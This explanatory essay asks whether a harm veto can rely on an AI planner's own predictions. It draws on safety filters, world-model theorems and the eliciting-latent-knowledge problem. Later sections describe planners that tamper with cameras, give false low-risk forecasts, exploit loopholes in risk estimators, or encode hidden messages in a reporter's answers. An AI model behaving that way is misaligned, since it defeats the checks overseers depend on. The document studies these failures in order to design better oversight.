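# Whether a harm veto can draw on the planner's own predictions of consequences

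## How a veto could use the planner's predictions

A harm veto is a filter that can block an AI system's proposed actions when they would cause harm, but cannot propose actions of its own. The proposals come from the planner, the part of the system that chooses actions by their expected results. To compare results before acting, a planner needs a world model, a learned or built-in model that predicts what follows from an action. In *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University, LeCun (2026) describes it as a causal model that predicts the outcome of an intervention on a system, given an observation of that system. The designs LeCun favours deliberately ignore details that are irrelevant or unpredictable.

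In a robot, the planner and the world model can be separate programs. In an agent built on a large language model, which issues commands, clicks buttons or calls other software, one network often has to both plan and predict. LeCun doubts that it predicts at all. In the lecture, he describes such agents as mapping situations directly to actions, with no way to imagine the effects. If he were right, there would be no predictions for a veto to use. Other researchers nonetheless use language models as world models, by giving the model a proposed action and having it write the likely consequences.

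A harm veto resembles the safety filters long used in robotics. In *The Safety Filter*, a review of the field, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) divide a filter into a monitor that checks the robot's intended action and an intervention that changes the action if the check fails, usually by substituting a safe one. A veto keeps the monitor, but its only intervention is to refuse the action, which is good enough only where doing nothing is tolerable. Pandya, Bland and colleagues, in *From Refusal to Recovery*, give an example where it isn't. An agent is driving a car toward an obstacle at high speed, and refusing to steer causes the crash.

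Almost any action carries some chance of harm, so a veto also needs a harm threshold, the predicted probability of harm above which it blocks an action. In *CORA* (2026), a safeguard for agents that operate a phone, one component gives each proposed action a risk score between 0 and 1, and the action runs only if its score is at or below a calibrated cut-off. Lowering the cut-off lets fewer harmful actions through but also blocks more harmless ones.

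Many existing filters predict only a short way ahead. Pandya and colleagues point out that guardrails for language-model agents typically learn from labelled text or from the outcome of a single step, while the damage may occur many steps later. A planner that predicts further ahead than its filter can produce a plan whose harm the filter doesn't predict, even if the planner isn't trying to evade it. The proposal is to let the veto use the planner's own predictions. The veto would then cover everything the planner predicts, and it would become better informed as the planner improved.

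Working versions of such a veto exist. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) examine systems in which a world model predicts the consequences of an agent's proposed action, and a gate then admits the action or sends it back for revision. By default, their experiments use the same underlying model to propose the action and to predict its consequences. They also test a weaker arrangement that is not a veto, because the agent can consult the prediction but is free to ignore it.

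### The probability of harm

The basic calculation is short. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, give a version of it for an agent that can observe its whole environment. Write *s* for the present state of the world, *a* for the proposed action and *s′* for a state that might follow. Then

P(harm | *s*, *a*) = Σ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × P(harm | *s′*), summed over all the possible states *s′*.

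For each predicted outcome, the veto multiplies the outcome's probability by the probability that the outcome is harmful. It then adds up the products and blocks the action if the total exceeds the threshold.

A harm veto can use the planner's world model to predict what an action leads to, since the planner has to make those predictions anyway. The veto needs another source for judging which outcomes are bad, because a planner can predict a state perfectly and contain nothing that marks it as bad. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) separate the two in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which proposes a design for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees. In their design, a world model describes how the system affects the world, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks the system's behaviour against both. They concede that harm is hard to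 formalise in general.

Philosophers have not settled how to define harm either. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) quotes one who calls the notion a "Frankensteinian jumble" and would replace it with better-behaved ones. Under the paper's own definition, an event harms someone if it causes an outcome worse for that person than a default level of well-being, and a different event would have led to a better outcome. In one of its cases, a self-driving car detects a stationary car ahead and steers into the safety fence without alerting its driver, Bob, who is injured. A collision would have injured Bob far more severely, but he claims that he would have found a way to avoid injury altogether if alerted. Whether the car harmed Bob depends on the default and on which alternatives count, and people can reasonably disagree about both. Better predictions from the planner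 would not resolve that disagreement, so somebody has to choose a definition before the veto can compute harm.

One shortcut is to let a language model judge which states are harmful. Bengio and colleagues mention this option and say the model's judgement may be unreliable. If the same model is also the planner, it supplies both factors in the sum, and a blind spot in the model can distort either.

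### The clinic freezer

Suppose an agent manages the equipment of a small clinic, and its operators tell it to save energy. It proposes switching off the backup freezer. The clinic's vaccines sit in the main freezer, and the agent's world model gives a 0.03 chance that the main freezer fails. If it fails, the vaccines spoil with probability 0.9 when the backup is off and 0.05 when the backup is on. If it keeps running, nothing spoils. Counting spoiled vaccines as the harm, the sums are:

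- backup off: 0.03 × 0.9 + 0.97 × 0 = 0.027
- backup on: 0.03 × 0.05 + 0.97 × 0 = 0.0015

A veto with a threshold of 0.01 blocks the switch-off and allows the agent to leave the backup running.

A filter that receives only the command blocks neither option, because the agent has permission to operate switches and the command to turn off one appliance looks like the command to turn off any other. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes fixed rules in one of them, OpenHands, that parse a command and look for patterns such as a catastrophic deletion. Rules of this kind are useful when the danger is visible in the command itself, but in the clinic it depends on a machine that isn't named in the command.

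The choice of threshold also calls for some caution, because actions that each fall within the limit can together carry a high risk of harm. Bengio and colleagues calculate that 25 actions with a harm probability of 0.1 each bring the chance of at least one harm to about 0.93. At the clinic's threshold of 0.01 per action, the chance is still about 0.22.

A fixed threshold can also block every option when all of them are risky. If the main freezer were old and had a 0.5 chance of failing, leaving the backup on would carry a harm probability of 0.025, and the veto would block even that. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a guardrail that compares the action with abstaining. It takes the logarithm of the odds of harm for each and blocks the action when the difference is too large. In the original example, the odds of spoiled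 vaccines are about 18 times higher with the backup off, a difference of 2.9 in natural logarithms. With the old freezer they are about 32 times higher, so the guardrail could still block switching the backup off while allowing it to stay on.

### Four ways to reach the predictions

All this assumes that the veto can get hold of the 0.03 and the 0.9. Designers have four ways of trying.

If other software can call the world model, the veto can run it on the proposed action. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) describes an early example, a robot with a "consequence engine" that intercepts its action selection. The engine uses an internal model of the robot and its surroundings to predict what each action would lead to, including whether a nearby human would fall into a hole. *Experiments in Artificial Culture* (2021) reports that the engine typically simulates 30 possible next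 actions, each for 10 seconds into the future. According to *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), the engine in a later humanoid robot specified what the robot should not do rather than what it should do. This is close to a veto, but the engine also created new goals when it predicted a violation, which a pure veto cannot do.

*Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) describes a cleaner version. The agent simulates each candidate action for a fixed number of steps and discards any that is predicted to break a safety condition at any step. If it discards every candidate, it defers. The simulation includes the candidate action at the first step and no actions afterwards, so it would miss harm that requires a second action from the agent. LeCun uses the same kind of prediction earlier, attaching guardrail costs to the predicted states while the planner is still searching, which shapes the plan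 instead of vetoing it.

A planner that writes text can also give the veto a forecast, meaning a stated prediction of consequences. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (2025), which documents a toolkit for building software agents, adds a "security_risk" field to each call the agent makes to a tool. The field is rated from low to high or marked "unknown", and actions above a configurable level wait for the user's approval. *Harness Engineering* confirms that the agent fills in the field itself, following instructions in its system prompt (the standing text that tells a model how to behave). This method takes little extra computation and works when nobody can isolate a world model inside the network. But the veto receives only a one-word rating, without the outcomes and probabilities behind it, so it cannot apply a separate definition of harm to them.

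A veto could also draw on the planner's internal state instead of its stated predictions. A network may represent that the backup protects the vaccines even if no output mentions it; researchers call this latent knowledge. Nobody can read such states by inspection. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that models which compress their observations into an internal state predict efficiently, but that the physical content they retain may not be directly visible. To use latent knowledge, a veto therefore needs a reporter, a component trained to answer questions from the internal state. Getting a model to report what it represents, even where people cannot check the answer, is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

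In self-critique, the same language model that proposed an action judges, in a separate query, whether it is safe. In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) used the agent's own base model to build a verifier that criticises proposed actions and rejects risky ones, after which the agent tries again. They expected this to help because language models that recognised a danger when asked about it often still took the dangerous action as agents. The models they tested are now old, but the design still makes sense for any model that judges better than it acts. However, the verifier gives a single verdict that doesn't separate its prediction of the consequences from its judgement of harm.

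### Three ways to fail

In the clinic, the veto can let the agent switch off the backup for three reasons. The evidence below supports or weakens the proposal depending on how it bears on each one.

The model may omit the vaccines, for example if the developers trained it to predict electricity use. It could have the main freezer's failure rate exactly right and still contain no outcome in which anything spoils, so the sum would be zero and the veto would allow the action. Wang and colleagues explain that a model trained for a task keeps the information needed for the task and its rewards, and that two situations that look identical for predicting reward may differ in a fact that safety depends on. Their example of a task-oriented model is MuZero, a game-playing program that plans well without reconstructing what it observes. All four methods of access fail here because the planner makes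 no predictions about the vaccines.

The model could also include the vaccines but underestimate the chance that the freezer fails. If it puts that chance at 0.01 instead of 0.03, the harm probability is 0.009, just under the threshold. Any estimate below about 0.011 has the same effect, so underestimating a rare event by a factor of three is enough to prevent a veto. Models also have the least data to learn from on rare events. Zhao and colleagues found that predictions of risk also became substantially less reliable at longer horizons, where the planner's predictions would be most useful to a veto.

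Sharing the model makes such errors worse. The planner proposed the switch-off partly because its model predicted little harm, and the veto then relies on the same mistaken prediction. A separate filter with its own estimate of the freezer might have caught the error. Wang and colleagues note that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. The plans that reach the veto may therefore be disproportionately the ones it will misjudge. Caution about the estimate can offset some of this, and Bayesian harm bounds attempt to make that caution precise by relying on the more pessimistic of the plausible world models.

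In the remaining case the forecast is false. The model represents both the 0.03 and the 0.9, but the forecast it gives the veto puts the probability of harm at 0.001. Training that rewards the planner for getting its actions approved could favour low figures without anyone intending it, even if the planner has nothing like a wish to deceive. Bengio and colleagues list a related open problem in their 2024 paper, that the agent proposing the actions may have learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator. Running the world model directly avoids relying on the planner's statement, and reading the internal state is an attempt to find what the planner actually represents. Using the stated forecast gives no protection against a false one, and self-critique may not either if the model also slants its verdicts.

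A false forecast differs from an honest mistake. Bengio and colleagues (2026) call a predictor "honest" if its answers are calibrated and do not depend on the effects of giving them, and they say that such a predictor can still be mistaken. Better data on freezers would correct a mistaken model but not a false forecast, and an operator who receives only the figure 0.001 cannot tell whether it is a mistake or a false forecast.

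## Mathematical results on what a planner's model contains

A harm veto can use the planner's prediction of a harm, such as spoiled vaccines, only if the planner makes that prediction. Some mathematical results prove that an agent competent at enough goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment. Others show that a planner can choose the best actions with a model that omits everything unrelated to its reward. Both are correct, and they differ mostly in how many goals the planner has to be good at.

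### The extraction theorem

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that receive a goal and choose actions to achieve it. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can always see which state it is in. The transition probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is either a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching a certain state and then taking a certain action, or a choice between several such sequences. The depth of a goal, *n*, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

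On every goal up to depth *n*, the agent must succeed with at least 1 − δ times an ideal agent's probability, where δ is the agent's failure rate. If δ is 0.2 and the ideal agent would succeed half the time, this agent must succeed at least 40% of the time.

Write *P* for the true probability that an action *a*, taken in state *s*, leads to state *s′*. According to the theorem, anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can compute an estimate *P̂*, with

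|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The guarantee gets tighter as δ falls and as the goals get longer. It doesn't depend on how developers built or trained the agent, so a network that maps situations directly to actions, which is how LeCun describes language-model agents, would still encode a world model if it were competent enough. The estimates cover one step at a time. In this kind of environment, that is enough to simulate a plan of any length, though errors build up.

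### Betting on spoiled vaccines

The algorithm behind the theorem offers the agent bets. When the clinic's backup freezer is off, the vaccines spoil with probability 0.027. Suppose that staff replace the stock after every loss and the agent's goal is to go through this situation 100 times. The agent succeeds only if it starts by pressing button A and the vaccines spoil at most *k* times, or starts by pressing button B and they spoil more than *k* times. A competent agent bets on the likelier outcome, so its first action shows which outcome is likelier. The algorithm raises *k* until the agent switches from B to A.

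| *k* | Probability of at most *k* losses | Probability of more than *k* losses | Ideal agent presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.245 | 0.755 | B |
| 2 | 0.491 | 0.509 | B |
| 3 | 0.715 | 0.285 | A |

The agent switches at 3, so the estimate is (3 − ½)/100 = 0.025. The algorithm uses only the first action, so no vaccines have to be spoiled to get this estimate. An agent with a failure rate of 0.2 might switch at 2 instead, where the two sides are almost equal, and the estimate would then be 0.015. Both estimates are above the clinic's threshold of 0.01, so the veto would block the switch-off in either case.

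However, 100 repetitions make a goal of depth 201. With only 20, the most likely number of losses is zero, so the agent bets on zero immediately and the procedure in the proof treats the probability as 0. Detecting this risk takes at least 26 repetitions. Rarer harms need much deeper goals. Even with an ideal agent, the theorem's formula guarantees an estimate of at least a third of the true value only at a depth of about 160 for a probability of 0.027, and about 4,500 for 0.001. Richens and colleagues accept that agents with limited depth or imperfect success may not have learned some low-probability transitions at all.

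A simpler algorithm, with weaker guarantees, was tested in a random environment of 20 states and 5 actions. The agents had learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour. With goals up to depth 10, the mean error in the recovered probabilities was 0.171 for the least trained agents and 0.066 for the most trained. Raising the depth to 100 cut the error for the most trained agents to 0.032, and raising it to 600 reduced it very little further. Every group of agents failed completely on some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, so it is encouraging that the method still worked. But these agents planned with an explicit learned model, which the algorithm had no access to. The experiment is therefore evidence that the algorithm can recover an existing model, but not much evidence about whether large networks have one. The remaining error is also about as large as the whole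 risk in the clinic, although the formula suggests that errors on rare outcomes should be smaller than average.

The recovered probabilities approximate the real environment, and the theorem does not establish that the agent plans with them. A variant closer to what a veto would query assumes that the agent is competent by the standards of its own model. The same algorithm then recovers that model, including its mistakes.

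*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and see only part of the state, provided δ is below ½. At ½, an agent could toss a coin on every bet, and its choices would reveal nothing. In an example with a true probability of 0.35, 20 attempts and a δ of 0.2, the estimate could be 0.25, 0.30 or 0.35.

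Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires the agent to do well only on average, and proposes a more direct way to estimate the probability it assigns to an outcome. The agent chooses between a bet that wins if the vaccines spoil and a lottery with a known chance of winning. A simple bet for or against spoilage would not distinguish a probability of 0.027 from one of 0.0015, because a competent agent would bet against spoilage in both cases. Suppose the probability is 0.027 and the lottery's chance rises from 0.005 to 0.995 in steps of 0.01. An ideal agent bets on the vaccines spoiling in the first three cases and takes the lottery in the other 97, which gives an estimate of 3/100, or 0.03. However, Nayebi's bound allows a root-mean-square error of 0.045 even when the agent's average shortfall is only 0.1%.

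### Harms the theorem does not reach

The guarantee covers only agents that are good at goals involving the harm. In the bets above, the agent has to pursue "at most two losses of vaccine" as competently as it saves electricity. If it has only learned to save electricity, the theorem implies nothing about its model of the vaccines. As Nayebi notes, no theorem of this kind can guarantee that an agent distinguishes between states that none of its goals test.

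Something similar happens when the agent can't see everything. The extension by Cifuentes requires goals about the real state of the world. If the goals concern only what the agent observes, even an optimal agent may know nothing about the state behind the observations. For instance, an agent whose goals are all about the freezer's temperature display needn't model what is happening to the vaccines inside. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) examines agents that have to infer hidden differences between environments, such as the age of a freezer, from experience. Anything it can establish about their knowledge of these differences concerns their memory, so a veto would have to query the planner with that memory in place.

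The theorem does not cover agents that look only one step ahead. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of even a perfect one-step agent put no limits on any transition probability. Such an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to produce the desired next state. If every action had the same chance of producing it, any choice would be optimal, whatever that chance was. The agent may still have a detailed model, but its competence is not evidence that it does.

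The assumption that the agent can get from any state to any other is also a problem for a harm veto, since the worst harms, such as a patient's death, are permanent. Nayebi's lottery bets avoid this problem because each concerns a single occasion.

Transition probabilities give the chance of spoilage with the backup off and with it on, but Nayebi proves that they don't generally determine what would have happened under the other action on the same occasion. A veto that only compares the two probabilities doesn't need this counterfactual, but one that uses the definition of harm from Beckers and colleagues does, because that definition depends on whether a different event would have led to a better outcome.

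### Models that keep only what affects reward

A planner trained for a single task can benefit from leaving details out of its model. In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) argue that a model with limited capacity should focus on what planning requires. Many planners give each state a value, the total reward they expect from then on, and update it by adding the immediate reward to the average value of the states that might come next. Two models are value equivalent if they produce the same updates for a given set of policies (ways of choosing actions) and value functions (assignments of values to states). The planner can then use the simpler model.

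Suppose the clinic's agent gets reward only for saving electricity. Over the coming weeks the main freezer will use 100 units if it keeps running and 60 if it fails. With the backup off, the true model has three outcomes:

- the freezer keeps running: probability 0.97, value −100
- it fails and the vaccines spoil: probability 0.027, value −60
- it fails and the vaccines survive: probability 0.003, value −60

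The expected value is −98.8. A model that merges the two kinds of failure into one state, with probability 0.03, also gives −98.8. So does a model in which vaccines never spoil. The planner acts identically with any of them, and no query to the merged model can recover the 0.9 chance that a failure spoils the vaccines, because the model doesn't contain it. (The planner would even count a broken freezer as a saving.)

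The veto can still use the merged model here. The model predicts freezer failures correctly because they affect electricity use, and someone who knows that vaccines must stay cold could supply the 0.9 from outside the model. This only works when the model happens to keep the cause of the harm.

Giving the planner more tasks brings its model closer to the true one. If the agent also had to order new stock, spoiled vaccines would reduce its later rewards, and the two kinds of failure would need different values. Grimm and colleagues prove that the set of value-equivalent models shrinks as one adds policies and value functions, until only the true model is left. With |*S*| states and |*A*| actions, *m* independent policies and *k* independent value functions leave up to |*S*|(|*S*||*A*| − *mk*) degrees of freedom in the transition probabilities. The bound reaches zero only when the policies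 cover every action and there are as many independent value functions as states. A realistic environment would require a huge number of value functions, so most planners' models can probably omit a lot.

Developers also benefit from these omissions. In experiments by Grimm and colleagues, value-equivalent models led to better policies than models of the same capacity trained to predict transitions, especially when the models were small.

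MuZero, the game-playing program mentioned earlier, learns this way. Its training compares predicted rewards, values and action choices with real ones or with the results of its own search, and never requires it to predict the next state. Grimm and colleagues suggest that this training covers an unusually wide range of policies and functions, so the model may retain more than the bare minimum. But *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) found that in two control tasks and the video game Breakout, MuZero's models were generally too inaccurate to evaluate policies. Accuracy fell as the policy moved away from the one that had gathered the training data. MuZero's search limits the effect of these errors by favouring familiar actions, for which the model is more accurate. A veto may need predictions about unfamiliar actions. For example, the guardrail that compares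 an action with abstaining needs a good forecast of what happens if the planner abstains, which it may rarely have done.

Putting the harm into the reward doesn't fully solve the problem. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) develops a looser version of value equivalence, in which the model must get each policy's long-run value right but not every one-step update. *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand, 2023) proves that this is enough for a planner that maximizes average reward but not for one that is sensitive to risk. If spoiled vaccines reduce the reward by 100, a 0.027 chance of spoilage has the same average effect as a certain loss of 2.7, so a model can swap one for the other without affecting a planner that maximizes average reward. A veto that took the probability of spoilage from that model would get the wrong answer.

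### What trained models retain

A model that may omit something won't necessarily do so. *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions* (Vakalis, 2026) tested this in artificial environments whose images mixed four task-relevant variables with a prominent distraction. A simple readout of the model's internal state recovered about 10% of the variation in the four variables when the model learned to predict a single value, and about 76% when it learned to predict all four. In cleaner tests, going from one independent training target to four raised the number of recoverable dimensions from one to four, but putting more weight on a single target added none.

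The results were much better when all four variables were plainly visible in every observation. Models that learned to reconstruct their observations then kept all four, whatever the reward. A planner trained on camera footage might therefore retain information about an open freezer door, but not necessarily about spoilage, which may leave no visible trace.

Patterns spread over time could be harder for a model to retain. In one exploratory test, a quantity that the model could work out only from successive observations accounted for about 0.3% of its prediction loss, and Vakalis could not recover it from the internal state. Training the model explicitly to predict the quantity made it recoverable. A freezer's slowly declining reliability might similarly have almost no effect on the next observation but a large effect on the risk. The environments were small and synthetic, and a failed readout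 doesn't prove that the information is absent, but the results fit the theory.

Language models probably have more information than MuZero about consequences outside their assigned task. They learn to predict text of all kinds, and Zhu (2026) points out in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that this text contains extensive descriptions of actions and their consequences. A capable language model running the clinic's equipment almost certainly has information about how warmth affects vaccines, even if its task is to save electricity. None of these theorems guarantees that it will apply that information to a particular plan, or report it.

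### When the planner must represent a harm

A planner needs to represent a harm when the harm affects which actions serve its goals. The reward may penalise the harm directly, or the harm may get in the planner's way. If staff would take away the agent's access after it lost a batch of vaccines, a planner that looks far enough ahead has a reason to predict the loss. Planners with more varied and longer-running goals need to represent more harms. A pure side effect, which never affects any of the planner's goals, can be missing from the model without making the planner worse at achieving them. But a veto is most useful against side effects, because the planner has no reason of its own to avoid them.

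Developers can narrow the gap by training the model to predict harms as well as rewards. Vakalis's tests suggest that explicit targets help, and *Physical AI* (2026) recommends richer targets for models that must answer a wider range of questions. In its example, a model that only has to predict whether a drawer opens can leave out the drawer's texture but must represent the latch. Someone still has to list the relevant harms in advance. The veto can also receive a probability of zero both for a harm the model omits and for one it predicts is impossible. Before trusting those zeros, developers should test the model on cases in which the vaccines spoiled.

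## The argument that a planner may know of harm and not report it

Even if the planner's model includes the spoiled vaccines, the veto still needs access to that prediction. If it gets the prediction by querying the planner, developers would have to train the planner to answer truthfully, and people can only reward answers they can check.

In 2016 Paul Christiano, who later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), described an early form of this difficulty as the informed oversight problem, in which an overseer rewards a less intelligent agent for its work. For example, an agent that should produce an original picture might plagiarize one from an obscure source. The overseer could paint a better picture, but that ability isn't enough to detect the copying when it has never seen the source. It therefore rewards the copy as much as it would original work.

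Arbital's *Informed oversight* puts the problem more formally. A strong agent B rewards a weaker agent A for an action *y* with B(*y*), an estimate of the action's true value U(*y*). Maximising the reward is equivalent to maximising the value only if A has no information that would improve B's estimate. But A may have such information, because it may have thought of something while choosing *y* that B did not. For instance, A might solve a Sudoku and hand over only part of the solution. B can find other solutions, but most of them won't match A's part, so B can't tell whether that part belongs to any full solution.

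With the Sudoku, A can settle the matter by revealing the rest of the solution. Checking a cat picture for a hidden message is harder, because revealing a message proves that it exists, but no short proof shows that a picture contains none. Christiano pointed out in a comment on the page that the overseer then needs a way to elicit the arguments against an action. A harm veto has the same problem, because a planner can demonstrate a harm by describing it, but a report that omits a harm looks just like a report on a harmless plan.

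### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers AI systems that may understand far more than the people who oversee them. Its example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that protects a diamond. People can watch the room through a camera but don't know how to operate the actuators, so an AI system operates them. The system's world model, called the predictor, takes camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show if the system carries them out. People judge the predicted videos, and another model learns to imitate their judgements. The planner runs many sequences through the predictor and picks one whose video looks good. The judgement works as a harm veto based on the planner's own predictions, but it only covers harm that shows up on video.

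Some action sequences put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera while a thief takes the real one. The predicted video looks fine, so the plan passes. This can happen even if the planner has no aim of deceiving people. If the best real defence keeps the diamond in view with probability 0.9, and tampering with the camera produces the same view with probability 0.99, a planner that searches for videos of a safe diamond will choose the tampering. More sensors would help, and Christiano and colleagues recommend them, but a sufficiently capable planner might find plans that fool every sensor. Christiano and colleagues would also rather people didn't have to keep adding sensors indefinitely to protect the diamond from their own system.

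The predictor must still represent the tampering in some form, or it could not have predicted the picture. Christiano and colleagues don't define knowledge, but they think a predictor clearly knows a fact when a feature of its computation reliably tracks that fact and its predictions are better as a result. In this sense, the predictor knows that there is a screen in front of the camera.

This argument may apply to the tampering but not to the theft. Once the screen is up, nothing on camera depends on whether the thief takes the diamond, so a model trained only to predict video could leave out the theft, just as a model trained to save electricity could leave out the vaccines. Basing the veto on whether the camera shows what is really happening is therefore safer than basing it on where the diamond is. In the clinic, the veto would depend on whether the freezer's display shows its true temperature.

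A truthful answer to that one question would repair the veto. People could reject every plan for which the answer was no, without understanding how the tampering worked or anything else about the predictor's internal state. The planner could search just as hard as before, because fooling the camera would no longer get a plan approved.

### Two reporters with the same score

Developers could attach a reporter that answers questions by reading the predictor's internal state. They would train it on cases where people are confident of the answer, such as when a weak AI operates the vault, and hope that it stays truthful in cases people can't follow. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible because the predictor already represents what is happening, and translating that into words may be the most natural way to answer. But they describe another reporter that would do equally well in training.

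To compare the two, they imagine that the predictor and the person each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which links show what depends on what. The person's network has variables for things like the diamond's location. The predictor's might have a variable for each point in space, recording what is there. A *direct translator* computes the person's variables from the predictor's. It goes through the points, finds the diamond, and reports whether the diamond is in the vault. A *human simulator* takes only the video and the actions from the predictor and computes what a person would conclude from them.

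Here is how each would answer the question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

| What happens | What people conclude | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | It is there | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | It is gone | No | No |
| A thief covers the camera with a crooked photograph and takes it | It is gone | No | No |
| A thief covers the camera with a perfect screen and takes it | It is there | No | Yes |

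People can label every case correctly except the one with the perfect screen. Both reporters get all the other cases right, so they have the same training loss, and it isn't obvious which one training would produce. If it produces the human simulator, the reporter gives the veto no information that people couldn't have inferred from the video, and the planner can again get tampering approved.

A human simulator would give the veto the false forecast described earlier, because it accurately reports what a person would believe rather than what the planner predicts. Mistakes in the labels would favour the human simulator. If people label 1,000 cases and get 10 wrong, the direct translator matches 990 of the labels and the human simulator matches all 1,000. Christiano and colleagues mostly assume perfect labels, so their argument doesn't depend on these mistakes.

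### Repairs and counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues test ideas with a game in which a "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter and a "breaker" looks for a conceivable case in which the method would produce a bad reporter. A single such case defeats the proposal. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited the public to play in early 2022. Its *ELK prize results* counts 197 proposals, of which 32 won prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 received honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. ARC awarded prizes to proposals that survived every counterexample it had listed so far, then published further counterexamples to the main families of winning proposals.

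A trusted person could enrich the training data by operating the vault, trying to fool colleagues who watch the video, and then labeling what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of three and exploits one, while a colleague checks three others and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates the colleague gives a wrong answer and is penalized in training. But a reporter that simulates a more thorough person, who checks all hundred, would get everything right in training and still miss an attack based on physics that no person understands.

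AI assistants might teach people the physics, but this could take a lot of resources. Gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks by many small adjustments, may discover regularities with fewer resources than it would take to explain them. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with a system that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second system might take far more resources to train. They want a solution that needs only slightly more resources than the predictor alone, because they expect strong incentives to deploy powerful planners even if that is risky.

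If both reporters answer every training question correctly, developers can add a penalty to the training loss so that training favours the reporter with the smaller penalty. Penalising complexity seems promising because the human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while the direct translator only needs to locate human concepts in the predictor.

But the translator may grow with the predictor, while the human simulator stays the same size. Suppose simulating a person takes 10 million parameters. If the predictor represents solid objects, a translator might need only 1 million, and the penalty would select it. If the predictor represents atoms or fields, translation might take 100 million, and the penalty would select the human simulator. This weakens the hope that the veto would improve along with the planner, since a better predictor may be harder to get honest answers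 from.

Penalising the reporter for computing time looks better. The predictor has already done the difficult inference, so the translator can reuse the results, while the human simulator has to reason from the video. This advantage could grow as the predictor grows. It may vanish if the training questions are too easy, because simulating a person would then take little time. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that some set of questions is hard enough to favour the translator, and they left this for further research.

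A variant penalises the reporter for relying on results that the predictor computes late. This should favour the translator, which can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out what happens to the diamond, over the human simulator, which needs the finished video. The variant fails if a thief first tampers with the camera undetectably and steals the diamond later. After the tampering, the predictor's state determines what people will believe but not yet whether the diamond will be stolen. A reporter that stops there and says the diamond is safe receives a smaller penalty than an honest one.

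**Consistency checks.** People could also compare the reporter's answers across cases. For example, two plans might be almost identical, except that the edge of the screen is visible in only one of the videos. If the reporter mentions tampering only for that plan, it is probably a human simulator. To pass many such checks, a human simulator would have to consider how it might answer in a huge number of other cases, so answering truthfully might be the easier way to stay consistent.

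The breaker replies that training could produce a reporter whose answers pass every check people know how to make. Usually more than one story fits the evidence. The computation needed to find a convincing one depends mainly on how people reason, so it might not increase with the size of the predictor. With a large enough predictor, it could be less than the computation needed to translate what the predictor knows. Christiano and colleagues call this argument "very far from watertight", and it seems weaker than the argument against penalising complexity.

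The human simulator must give the same answer whenever the video is the same, but the translator distinguishes a safe diamond from a hacked camera that shows one. Some entrants therefore proposed rewarding reporters whose answers change with the predictor's internal state. A modified human simulator could also earn this reward. If a person who saw the video would think there was a 5% chance that the diamond was gone, the simulator could use the internal state as a random seed and answer "gone" 5% of the time. Its answers would vary with the state but contain no information about which diamonds were actually missing.

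A more popular proposal rewarded the reporter for answers that help another AI, for instance to guess the predictor's internal state. This brings back the problem of hidden messages, because a reporter could score well by encoding information in its phrasing. Limiting the reporter to a few possible answers prevents that, but it could still encode information in its answers to questions that people can't settle from the video, such as, in many cases, whether someone has tampered with the camera. ARC considers this last counterexample harder to construct than the others, and it awarded prizes to proposals that only this counterexample could defeat.

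### Translating the model's concepts

Many of the counterexamples assume that the predictor's concepts are difficult to match to human ones. Christiano and colleagues call this matching task *ontology identification*, where an ontology is the set of things someone uses to describe the world.

They arrived at it through another attempt to improve the training data. People would search for whatever change to their own Bayes net gave the best predictions, instead of learning the predictor's physics from assistants, and then label cases using the improved network. But the best network might have no variable for a diamond or a thief, in which case people could predict every video and still be unable to say whether the diamond was safe.

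The mismatch could take several forms. A predictor might work at a lower level than people do, representing atoms instead of objects, or at a higher level, forecasting events from patterns in whole societies without representing any individual's beliefs. Christiano and colleagues worry most about mismatches too messy to fit either description. They cite large language models, whose internal computations include some structures that researchers recognise and much that they don't.

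People define harm in terms of things like spoiled vaccines. If the clinic's model tracks heat flow and the condition of individual molecules, it may predict the outcome perfectly and still have no variable that means "spoiled". Somebody has to specify which molecular conditions count as spoiled before the veto can use the prediction.

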